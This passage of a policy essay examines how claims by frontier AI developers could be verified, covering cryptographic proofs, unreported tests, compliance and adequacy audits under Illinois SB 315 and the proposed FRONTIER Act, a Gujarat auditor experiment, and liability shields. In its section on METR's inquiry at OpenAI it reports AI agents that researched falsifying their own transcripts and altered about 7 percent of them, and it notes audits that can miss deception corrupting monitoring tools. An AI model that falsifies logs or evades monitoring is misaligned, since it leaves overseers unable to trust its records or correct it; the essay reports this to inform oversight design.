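Producing the proof is much slower. Liang and colleagues estimate that a text of 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They added up measurements of the separate parts, made with artificial data, and did not run a complete proof on a real model. At 131 seconds each, proving ten attempts at each of 400 questions would take about six days on a single graphics chip. Frontier models are many times larger, and tests that let a model work for hours produce far more text.

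Other systems show how hard it is to handle large models without using a lot of computing power. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model's work layer by layer and reports proofs of about 83 kilobytes for a 12-layer model, a tiny one by current standards. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system that can handle DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and whose proofs stay the same size however large the model is. But a proof that is short and quick to check can still take a great deal of computation to produce.

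The procedure in zkLLMPoT has two other drawbacks for dangerous subjects. The developer sees the questions after committing to the model, so the auditor needs new questions for the next model, whereas an enclave can keep the questions secret. The proof also covers a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers, so someone still has to show that this copy behaves like the model on sale.

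### Tests that nobody reports

None of these methods can show that a developer reported every test it ran. Trask and colleagues cite research finding that a leading AI company tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the one that scored best. An enclave could have issued a genuine certificate for that score without revealing that other versions had been tested.

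A developer would be tempted to publish its model's lowest score on a chemical weapons test. Suppose the model has a 20 percent chance of scoring below the danger threshold in any one run. The chance that at least one of ten runs scores below it is then about 89 percent (1 − 0.8^10). The developer could publish a run below the threshold with a valid proof and leave out the other nine.

A public log that automatically recorded every run in the enclave would expose this, unless the company first practiced on its own computers. A test plan published in advance would help more. Medical researchers commonly publish one, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* calls the practice "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. A plan still can't reveal dangers that the company never thought to test for or chose to leave out.

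## Can independent auditors verify the reports?

An auditor with access to a developer's files could settle many questions that readers of a published report can't. In the gas attack case, the dates of the chemical test and the end of training would be enough to show that the developer broke its promise. But an auditor can compare the dates only if the developer provides both, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be less thorough.

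### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework, while an adequacy assessment judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) sensibly separates the two, since a company could truthfully call itself "independently audited" after either.

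| Question about the gas case | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Did staff test the finished model, as the framework promised? | Yes, from the test and training records | Only if the assessor also checks practice |
| Is the company's danger threshold low enough? | No | Yes, as a matter of judgment |
| Did the transparency report describe the tests accurately? | Only if the audit covers the report | Only if the assessor checks the report's claims |
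| Would the safeguards stop a skilled attacker? | No | Partly, by trying to defeat them |
| Will the company still run the safeguards next month? | No | No |

A compliance auditor can determine whether a company kept a commitment only if the commitment was specific. Homewood and colleagues warn that some commitments are so vague that a reviewer may have to report that compliance is impossible to determine. An adequacy assessor could object to a vague commitment, but two competent assessors might disagree about how dangerous a model is if it scores 55 percent on a chemistry test. A court would therefore find a compliance audit easier to use as a condition for legal protection.

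### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine notes that neither California nor New York requires them. The requirement in SB 315 applies to a company from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

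The developer chooses the auditor. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor's signed report must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real power to carry it out.

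The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so the families in the gas case could demand it in discovery, even though state officials see only a redacted copy.

The Illinois auditor must also check compliance with the Act's whole section on frameworks and reports, including its ban on materially false or misleading statements. To check this properly, the auditor has to compare the transparency report with the test records. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit would cover only compliance with the framework. Either audit should catch the broken promise in the gas case, but only the Illinois auditor would also have to address the misleading report.

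The federal bill would give the auditor stronger access than SB 315 does. It would entitle the auditor to "timely access to all materials, records, personnel, systems", while SB 315 provides access to necessary materials and does not mention interviews. In the gas case, asking the engineers which version they tested would be the quickest way to learn the truth.

Under both texts, the developer may restrict copying and note-taking and may require the auditor to read documents on its premises. Outsiders with access to secrets create a risk. Homewood and colleagues cite research that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. But an auditor who can't keep notes will struggle to defend a finding if the developer disputes it.

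### Licensed assessors in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would require every large developer to undergo the yearly compliance audit. It would also require an adequacy assessment for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months. These companies would have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO).

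To get a license, an organization would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods current. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The IVO would then assess the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, including those for models the company uses only internally. Such a review might have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

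The IVO would have to report to the government and the company simultaneously, at least every six months. Each report would have to describe any material limit on the IVO's access. If a company refused to release its training logs, for example, officials would learn that the assessor had not seen them. The lead assessor would also certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material.

The bill sets short deadlines for what follows:

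- Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO how it will carry out the recommended corrections.
- Within seven more days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether those steps are enough.
- Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer sends the government a summary of the findings, with that opinion.
- If the IVO later decides that a favorable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to file a new report.
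- If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can order the company to suspend the model.

These rules would give an assessor's findings much more force than they would have in Illinois, where the audit clause does not require the developer to fix anything. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would penalize a developer for failing to respond to the assessment, but its assessment rules do not require the developer to adopt the IVO's recommended corrections. Unless the danger is imminent, a developer can meet its duty by explaining why it disagrees.

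### Voluntary audits

California's voluntary scheme, SB 813, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state will set requirements for IVOs' expertise, methods and independence, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Another California bill, AB 1405, also regulates auditors rather than developers. As introduced in 2025, it would require AI auditors to enroll with the state and let the public report their misconduct.

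In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator who works alongside the staff might notice a skipped test before the release instead of a year later. The value of this arrangement depends on whether the evaluator can publish findings that the company dislikes.

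Later that month six companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company could drop its auditor without breaking any law.

### What an auditor would have to see

Homewood and colleagues sort an auditor's evidence into four tiers. Each tier would tell an auditor something different about the gas case:

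| Evidence | Examples | What the auditor would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Published reports, organization charts, board minutes | Someone is responsible for testing, and the board heard that the tests went well |
| Procedural | Internal test reports, written procedures, approval emails | Staff ran a chemical weapons test and a manager approved the release |
| Operational | Staff interviews, message threads, watching people work | The engineers remember testing an earlier version |
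| Technical | Test results, system logs, access to the model | The tested files differ from the released ones |

An auditor who stopped at the structural tier would probably approve the company. Homewood and colleagues offer that tier alone as a "minimalist" option for a voluntary review. Such a review is cheap and keeps the company's secrets safe, but it would mostly confirm that the company has described itself consistently.

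The auditor also has to turn each promise into something to check, which engineers and accountants call a control. For example, "We test every finished model" could become a rule that nobody may approve a release until the tested model's hash matches that of the model to be released. The auditor can then examine a random sample of releases and count the violations.

A random sample can miss rare failures. Suppose a company released 40 models and updates in a year and skipped the promised test for three of them. An auditor who examined ten at random would have about a 59 percent chance of picking at least one of the three. Examining all 40 is better if the company keeps the hashes, because a computer can compare the hashes in minutes.

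Interviews are harder to standardize. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. They also warn that staff may hold back because they fear retaliation or fear that an admission will later help prove negligence. If a company's legal protection depended on the audit, it might lose its whole defense because an engineer admitted to testing the wrong version. Private interviews would help, but the company would still know who ran the test.

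### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can do very different amounts of work and both report that a company complied. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four assurance levels so that readers know how far to trust the result. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss |
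|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangers that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between the documents and what staff did; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Sloppy work, cherry-picked results, and broken promises in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
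| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring tools |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At level 1, the auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value. If the head of safety in the gas case said that staff had tested the finished model, the auditor would probably accept this. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and confirms that the model it is examining is the one on sale, so it would probably find the mismatch.

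Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider level 3 very difficult at present and level 4 infeasible. Several of them work for organizations that assess AI companies, including AVERI and METR, so they have some interest in seeing demand for audits grow, although their levels make audits look less reassuring than the industry might like.

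Neither SB 315 nor the FRONTIER Act specifies a level for the compliance audit. An auditor could therefore conclude that a developer "substantially complied" after three weeks of reading documents or after six months of tests and interviews. The auditor has to describe its method, so a careful reader could tell which kind of audit it was, unless the developer redacts that description. Cost also matters, because the maximum Illinois fine for a first violation is $1 million, about the price of one level 2 audit.

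Brundage and colleagues also point out that an audit could correctly find a company's main product well controlled but miss a riskier internal model. Even a correct result can go out of date within days if the company adds a tool or relaxes a filter. They would therefore make each certificate conditional on details such as the model version and its safeguards, and withdraw the certificate automatically when those change. Under SB 315, a developer could pass its audit in January, change its safeguards in February and advertise the result until the following January.

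### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is the best recent example of what outsiders can learn by working inside a frontier developer. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August 2026. They reviewed more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

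OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. It invited the team back twice after they questioned how it had assembled the data and pointed out that some was missing. The team learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was an agent's name. A reviewer who left after two days would have misunderstood who was organizing much of the work.

OpenAI set the limits of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers events between June 26 and July 13, mostly in the last week. It excludes earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. METR established a good deal about what the agents did, but it did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims.

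METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. Three people could not read that many long transcripts, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as "often-unreliable". The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI* adds that the model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. There is no sign that the model hid anything, but an accountant would not normally accept such a conflict of interest.

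The agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. Auditors usually trust system logs more than what people tell them. If the model can alter the logs, the auditor needs a copy that the model can't reach.

OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report, except for the general scope and terms of the work. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR stands by its findings, but it discloses that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this pressure, but an auditor should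 not be under it.

A reader commenting on the online version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted companies to give investigators the sort of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since asked for more access too, so that investigators can run the models involved, reproduce the behavior, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

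METR has also reviewed a developer's written safety argument, Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. In its published review, METR agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible, but disputed parts of the reasoning. This was closer to an adequacy assessment than a compliance audit, since METR was judging whether the evidence supported the conclusion. Readers could not have learned from Anthropic's report alone which of its arguments an informed outsider found weak.

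A later pilot looked at companies rather than single models. It covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's work. All four companies gave METR access voluntarily, but a law matters most for companies that would refuse.

### What happened when Gujarat changed its auditors' incentives

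The strongest evidence about auditor independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many plants to choose and pay their own private auditors, who measured the plants' pollution and reported it to the regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

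They took 473 plants, randomly placed 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements proved accurate.

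Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 percent did. Many auditors reported readings just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations.

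The researchers introduced the changes together, so we can't tell which one mattered most. But the experiment shows that an auditing scheme can run for years and produce properly completed reports while giving the regulator almost no accurate information.

Measured against Gujarat, most of the AI rules look like the old system:

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who rechecks the work |
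|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Nobody as a matter of routine |
| Gujarat, new rules | Random assignment | A central fund | Independent technicians, on a random sample |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Nobody under the audit clause |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The developer | The developer | Nobody under the audit clause |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | The developer, from a licensed pool | Presumably the developer, under rules still to come | Another IVO, if federal officials order it |
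| METR's inquiry | OpenAI, by invitation | METR, with free use of OpenAI's models | Nobody |

Illinois and the House bill forbid fees that depend on the audit's result. That rule is necessary but weak, because an auditor that reports problems can still lose next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues agree and call for payment methods that don't make auditors dependent on the companies they examine. They also suggest cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They note that regulators in other industries worry when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. With so few frontier developers to audit, a specialist firm could hardly stay below that share.

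Lawmakers could copy much of the Gujarat design. The FRONTIER Act would already collect fees from large developers to run a federal register, and a similar fee could pay for auditors assigned by the government. The bill would also let the Under Secretary order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This power would deter bad audits better if the law required rechecks of a random share of audits every year, because auditors would know that any audit might be checked.

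The Gujarat rules suit compliance audits better than adequacy assessments. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the two readings, and a second auditor can likewise recheck test dates, hashes and exam scores. It is harder to recheck a judgment that a company's safeguards are good enough. Random assignment might also send an auditor who knows only cybersecurity to judge a chemistry test.

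### Should auditors have immunity?

The case for the immunity that the FRONTIER Act would give IVOs is mostly financial. If an IVO charged $2 million for an assessment, the gas attack followed, and the families of the 150 dead each sought $5 million, the claims would total $750 million, 375 times the fee. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors facing such liability may refuse to examine the most dangerous systems, which most need examining.

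The objection is that immunity also protects careless auditors. If the IVO in the gas case never compared the test date with the end of training, the families could not recover damages from it for that mistake. The exception for willful misconduct would not apply to an IVO that acted consistently with its legal duties. Businesses that lost property in the attack could not sue the IVO at all, because the exception does not cover property.

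The bill relies on the threat of losing a license to keep IVOs careful. An IVO would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This is a serious threat, but it could lead IVOs to fill their reports with warnings to protect themselves. Officials might also hesitate to revoke a license if only two or three organizations had one. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making misrepresentations but sets no fine for doing so.

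The immunity covers only losses from a catastrophe, so it would not protect an IVO from a lawsuit by its own client, the developer, which is another threat that Brundage and colleagues describe. An honest but critical report could hurt a company's sales or share price, and the company might sue its auditor. Brundage and colleagues would protect good-faith auditing that follows accepted practice, as long as this does not leave a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable.

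The House bill avoids that gap by leaving the developer open to suit. If a state combined the bill with a shield like the one in SB 3444, the families might have nobody to sue for negligence. Capping an auditor's liability at some multiple of its fee would be a better compromise, because a careless IVO would still pay something and a small one could still buy insurance.

### Are there enough qualified auditors?

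Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the people who could do this work. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies, insurers and philanthropists pay for regular estimates. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, report each year on how many IVOs have licenses and whether they can meet demand.

Auditors would have few customers. Homewood and colleagues counted 12 companies with published safety frameworks in May 2025. If each bought one level 2 audit a year at about $1 million, the market would be worth about $12 million a year, which is very little to a global accounting firm. Homewood and colleagues doubt that the largest firms would find the work attractive.

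Expertise is the harder problem. Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of firm and rated none of them highly on both AI knowledge and experience of compliance reviews. The big accounting firms know how to run an audit but have little background in frontier AI, while specialists such as METR and Apollo Research know frontier AI but have little audit experience and few staff. In a joint team, an accounting firm could check approvals and records while a specialist reran the tests. But each might assume the other had checked whether the tested model was the released one, so one of them has to be responsible for the whole result.

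The laws deal with a possible shortage of auditors differently. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would not have to hire an IVO or get an adequacy assessment until a year after the first IVO with room for a client is licensed. In Illinois, audits start in January 2028 whether or not good auditors are available. California's deadline for certifying IVOs falls on the same day, too late to help Illinois developers choose their first auditors. A company that can't find a strong auditor by then will probably hire a weak one, since SB 315 requires only "demonstrated competence" and doesn't create a license to prove it.

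Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier AI experts own shares in developers, and that excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let other experts help if they disclose what they own. They also suggest training university researchers, who have many of the technical skills and fewer ties to developers. That might produce enough people by 2028 to compare hashes and repeat tests. It will take longer to find chemists who can judge whether a test would detect a model's ability to help someone make nerve gas.

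## Does protection in return for disclosure make developers more careful?

A developer that expects to pay for a disaster has a financial reason to prevent one, and a liability shield removes part of that reason. The shield might still make the developer more careful if it had to do something useful to keep its protection and faced a real chance of losing it.

### Liability and regulation together

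*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability and regulation as ways of getting companies to take care. Under liability, each company decides how much to spend on care, using what it knows about its own risks. But victims may not sue, and the company may not have enough money to pay them, so it acts as if the harm were smaller than it is. The cost it weighs is the chance of an accident, times the chance of a lawsuit, times the smaller of the harm and its own assets.

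Regulation doesn't depend on lawsuits or on a company's wealth. But a regulator that can't tell risky companies from safe ones has to set one standard for all, which will be too strict for some and too lax for others.

Shavell gives an example in which companies could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. With regulation alone, the best rule requires every company to spend at least $86.12 on care. If each company has $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90 percent of the time, the regulator can lower the minimum to $70, because the threat of a lawsuit leads most companies to spend more than that. If each company has only $60,000 in assets and victims sue half the time, liability adds nothing and the best minimum is $86.12 again.

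Using both liability and regulation is therefore usually best, unless liability is very weak or works perfectly. Shavell notes that the law broadly follows this pattern, since complying with a regulation does not normally protect a company from lawsuits. His later paper, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), adds administrative cost to the comparison. Courts cost money only after someone is harmed, whereas inspectors cost money every year.

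*Coordinating Sanctions in Tort* (Logue, 2010) argues that tort law should give way completely to a regulation only if the regulation requires the right amount of care and the regulator fully enforces it. SB 3444 would have met neither condition.

### A $20 million precaution

Suppose a new model has a 1 percent chance of contributing to a disaster that does $10 billion of harm. The developer could halve that chance by spending $20 million on further tests and better safeguards. This spending is well worth it for society because it reduces the expected harm from $100 million to $50 million.

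Under full liability, the developer pays for all the harm whenever the disaster happens, so the precaution is also worth buying for the developer. If a shield instead protects the developer unless the victims prove recklessness, and they have a 5 percent chance of proving it, the developer's expected bill without the precaution falls to $5 million. The developer then has no financial reason to spend $20 million on reducing that bill.

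| Legal position | Expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $100 million | $70 million | Yes |
| Shield, lost only for recklessness | $5 million | $22.5 million | No |
| Shield plus a promise to take the precaution, 10% chance of proving a breach | $14.5 million | $22.5 million | No |
| The same, 30% chance of proving a breach | $33.5 million | $22.5 million | Yes |

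The second row assumes that the precaution doesn't affect the chance of proving recklessness. But even if the precaution ruled out a finding of recklessness, the company would spend $20 million to save $5 million.

The last two rows add a framework in which the developer promises to take the precaution. If it breaks the promise and the victims prove this after a disaster, it loses the shield and pays in full. If they can't prove a breach, they still have their 5 percent chance of proving recklessness. If b is the chance that they prove the breach, breaking the promise costs the company $5 million + b × $95 million. Keeping it costs $22.5 million, which is cheaper only if b is greater than about 18 percent.

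Even an 18 percent chance of proving a breach may be hard to reach, because the victims would have to discover what the company skipped, find records of it and persuade a court that this broke the promise. The threshold is higher if a proven breach only restores ordinary negligence law, as it would have under SB 3444. If the victims then won half their cases, keeping the promise would pay only when the chance of proving a breach exceeded about 39 percent.

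The company can save money by leaving the precaution out of its framework. It then pays $5 million on average, however good investigators are, because it never promised to take the precaution.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example assumes that the developer can pay $10 billion. A company worth $3 billion could lose no more than that, so under full liability the precaution would save it $15 million on average and cost $20 million. A company needs at least $4 billion in assets before full liability makes this precaution worthwhile. Liability is therefore a stronger incentive for the richest developers than for a startup, and it is weakest for the worst disasters. Weil accepts this limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, since he thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.

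Insurance could make developers more careful if insurers charged careless ones more. But according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers can't see whether the risk controls that companies claim to have exist. If a policy costs the same with or without a precaution, a fully insured company has even less reason to take it. A shield would make this worse, because a company that can't lose a lawsuit has little need for liability insurance. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* when they criticized the idea that insurance could work without liability.

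Reputation still gives developers a reason to be careful, because a disaster would drive away customers even if the victims could never sue. If the lost business exceeded $3.5 billion, the precaution would be worth paying for even with the shield. Losses that large are plausible for a famous company that sells to hospitals and banks, though less so if the public never learned which model the attackers had used. Many people at AI companies also take these dangers seriously for reasons other than money, and a board that fears bankruptcy would pay more than $20 million to avoid a small chance of it.

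The most important simplification is comparing the shield with full liability, which developers do not face today. Under negligence law, the families have to prove that the developer was careless. Suppose a developer that takes the precaution is not liable because it was reasonably careful, and one that skips it would lose in court some percentage of the time. The precaution then saves the developer money if that percentage is above 20. If the families' chance of winning is only 10 percent, the developer won't buy the precaution with or without a shield. The shield then does little damage to safety, although it still takes away the families' compensation. Nobody knows the true percentage, because no court has decided a case like this.

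### The case for conditional protection

Dean Ball gives the fullest defense of conditional protection in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He was then a fellow at Fathom, the group that sponsored California's SB 813. Ball argues that AI is a platform technology like the telephone or electricity. People defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company. Intelligence is useful for almost everything people do, so he doubts courts could find any misuse that a developer could not have foreseen.

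He also thinks courts would write poor safety standards. Judges and jurors have no special knowledge of AI, and the order in which cases arrived would determine which questions they settled. One bad ruling could delay American developers for months. Plaintiffs tend to sue the richest company instead of the most culpable one. Only about half the money that defendants pay in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent in the federal program that compensates people injured by vaccines.

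In Ball's plan, licensed private bodies would write the standards, check each developer once a year and compete for its business. Competition could push standards down, so if the government revoked a body's license for negligence, every developer that body had certified would lose its protection. This would give careful developers a reason to avoid a lax certifier that also served careless developers. The protection would not cover developers that were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

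The comparison with telephones is weaker than it looks, because a phone company doesn't listen to calls, while a model has to process a request for help making nerve gas to answer it, and the developer can train it to refuse. Electricity and telephone companies also got their protection along with heavy regulation, as Ball acknowledges.

Supporters also expect more disclosure. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested that safe harbors could encourage companies to report risks early enough for someone to act. They wanted the public to get broad findings and trusted technical bodies to get the sensitive details. The participants had no measurements showing that safe harbors increase disclosure, but the expectation is reasonable because a frank report is less dangerous to a company that victims can't sue.

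The invented example shows how such a bargain could succeed. The shield saves the developer up to $65 million compared with full liability, so a state could demand a lot in return. Suppose a certifier required the $20 million precaution, always noticed if it was missing and charged $1 million. The developer would expect to pay $23.5 million in total, far less than the $70 million it would expect to pay otherwise, so it would join the scheme and take the precaution.

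The scheme works only if the developer fears being sued. If the families had a 10 percent chance of winning under existing law, the developer's expected liability without the precaution would be $10 million, and it would stay out of the scheme. Leicht's *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* makes the same objection to Ball's plan, which needs developers to keep fearing tort law enough to opt in. The state can therefore demand the most in return for legal protection when lawsuits are a serious threat, but it also gives up the most by granting protection then.

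Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* now considers voluntary schemes with legal benefits suitable for ordinary injuries and property damage, but argues that for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control the stakes "are too high to leave participation optional." This is a surprising position for one of the movement's main backers, because SB 3444 would have applied a voluntary scheme to these same disasters.

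### The case for keeping liability

*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) argues that liability gives a developer a reason to look for precautions that the rules don't mention. For example, after the invented developer has taken the required precaution, its engineers might find another that costs $10 million and would halve the remaining risk. Under full liability, this would save the company $25 million in expected liability, so it would buy the precaution. Under the shield, the saving would be only $1.25 million, so a company with a valid certificate would not buy it.

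Liability also protects people who have no other influence over the developer. Customers who dislike a model can switch to another one, but the people in the railway station never chose the model that helped the attackers. Weil adds that legislators can make developers pay for the harm AI does without first agreeing on how dangerous it is, because a developer whose model turns out to be harmless pays nothing.

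A weakness of that last argument is that the effect of liability depends on what the company believes about the risk. If the true risk is 1 percent but managers think it is 0.1 percent, they expect the precaution to save only $5 million, so they don't buy it. In an extension of his model, Shavell finds that regulation can correct for this when the regulator knows something about the danger that companies don't.

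Weil's strongest arguments also support strict liability, not the negligence law that SB 3444 would have displaced. He expects courts in negligence cases to ask narrow questions, such as whether the company used well-established safety techniques, and probably not whether it should have built such a capable model at all. An essay in Lawfare describes tort law's role as "important, albeit subsidiary" and favors administrative regulation if only one of the two is possible. Removing negligence claims would therefore do less harm than a reader of Weil might think, but the essay argues for keeping tort law at least until there is meaningful regulation.

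Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358. Like Illinois's SB 3444, it uses the test of whether an AI system did something that would be unlawful if a human did it, but under SB 358 meeting that test would help the victims. The developer would have to pay if neither the user nor any company that modified the model had intended or could have foreseen the conduct. If a jury would infer intent from a human's behavior, it would presume that the AI system had the same intent unless the developer proved otherwise. The bill would not help the families in the gas attack, though, because the attackers meant to kill.

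*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) opposes a shield but accepts that fear of lawsuits leads companies to bury the findings of their own investigations, citing evidence from cyber insurance. It recommends mandatory disclosure and anonymous reporting to a public incident database, and warns against "blanket immunity in exchange for certification". Brundage and colleagues propose a smaller reward than a shield. A company that found its own violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it promptly and corrected it could receive a reduced penalty or, in some cases, immunity. Under that rule, the developer in the gas attack would have benefited from admitting before the attack that it had tested the wrong version.

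### Ohio's cybersecurity safe harbor

Ohio has had a similar bargain for data breaches since November 2018. A company sued in tort for failing to protect personal data has an affirmative defense if it had a written security program, complied with it, and based it on a recognized framework such as NIST's. If the framework is revised, the company has a year to update its program. The required program depends on the company's size, its resources and how sensitive its data is.

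Of the older regimes, Ohio's looks most like SB 3444, because a company that writes a plan and follows it escapes a negligence claim. But Ohio requires the company to start from someone else's standard and to maintain the program, so the company can't drop its safeguards after the first day. However, Ohio doesn't require the company to publish the program or show it to an official, and a court looks at the program only after a breach.

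There is little evidence either way. Courts seem to have issued few if any decisions on whether a company had earned the defense in Ohio's data breach law, and no published study appears to have measured whether the law reduced breaches. Its effect would be hard to isolate, since companies that adopt a security framework may already be the careful ones. Utah and Connecticut passed similar laws in 2021, though Connecticut's protects companies only from punitive damages. The laws' popularity with legislators is little evidence that they work. The effect of such a law on AI disasters would be even harder to measure, because they are rarer than data breaches, which happen often enough to count.

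### Forecasts to investors

Executives had been reluctant to publish forecasts because shareholders sued when the forecasts turned out wrong. Congress wanted companies to tell investors more about their prospects, so in 1995 it passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which protects a company from private suits over a forecast that comes with "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong. Several federal appeals courts read this to protect even a forecast that the company knew was false, if the warnings were good enough. The Securities and Exchange Commission can still sue.

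This safe harbor produced more disclosure. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) studied 523 computer and drug companies. After the Act, more of them published forecasts, and the average number of forecasts per company rose. The increase was larger among companies that had been at greater risk of a lawsuit, as we would expect if fear of lawsuits had been discouraging forecasts.

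Safety reports resemble the risk warnings more than the forecasts. Nelson and Pritchard (2016), in *Carrot or Stick?*, found that while risk warnings were voluntary, companies at greater risk of being sued listed more risks, updated them more and described them more readably. After the commission made the warnings compulsory in 2005, the other companies' warnings improved and the gap narrowed. The offer of legal protection therefore worked best on companies that felt threatened by lawsuits.

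Courts have had trouble deciding whether a warning was honest. In *Asher v. Baxter International* (2004), a medical supplies company missed its forecasts, and investors complained that its warnings had stayed the same while its risks changed. The federal appeals court in Chicago refused to dismiss the case because, without discovery, it could not tell whether the company had disclosed the risks it considered most important at the time. A court reading a developer's transparency report would have the same difficulty.

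Securities reporting differs from AI reporting in two large ways. A company's next quarterly results soon show whether its forecast was right, while a statement that a model is safe could go untested for years. The Act also protects predictions but not false statements about existing facts, so a developer's claim that it had tested the finished model would get no protection.

### Approved medical devices

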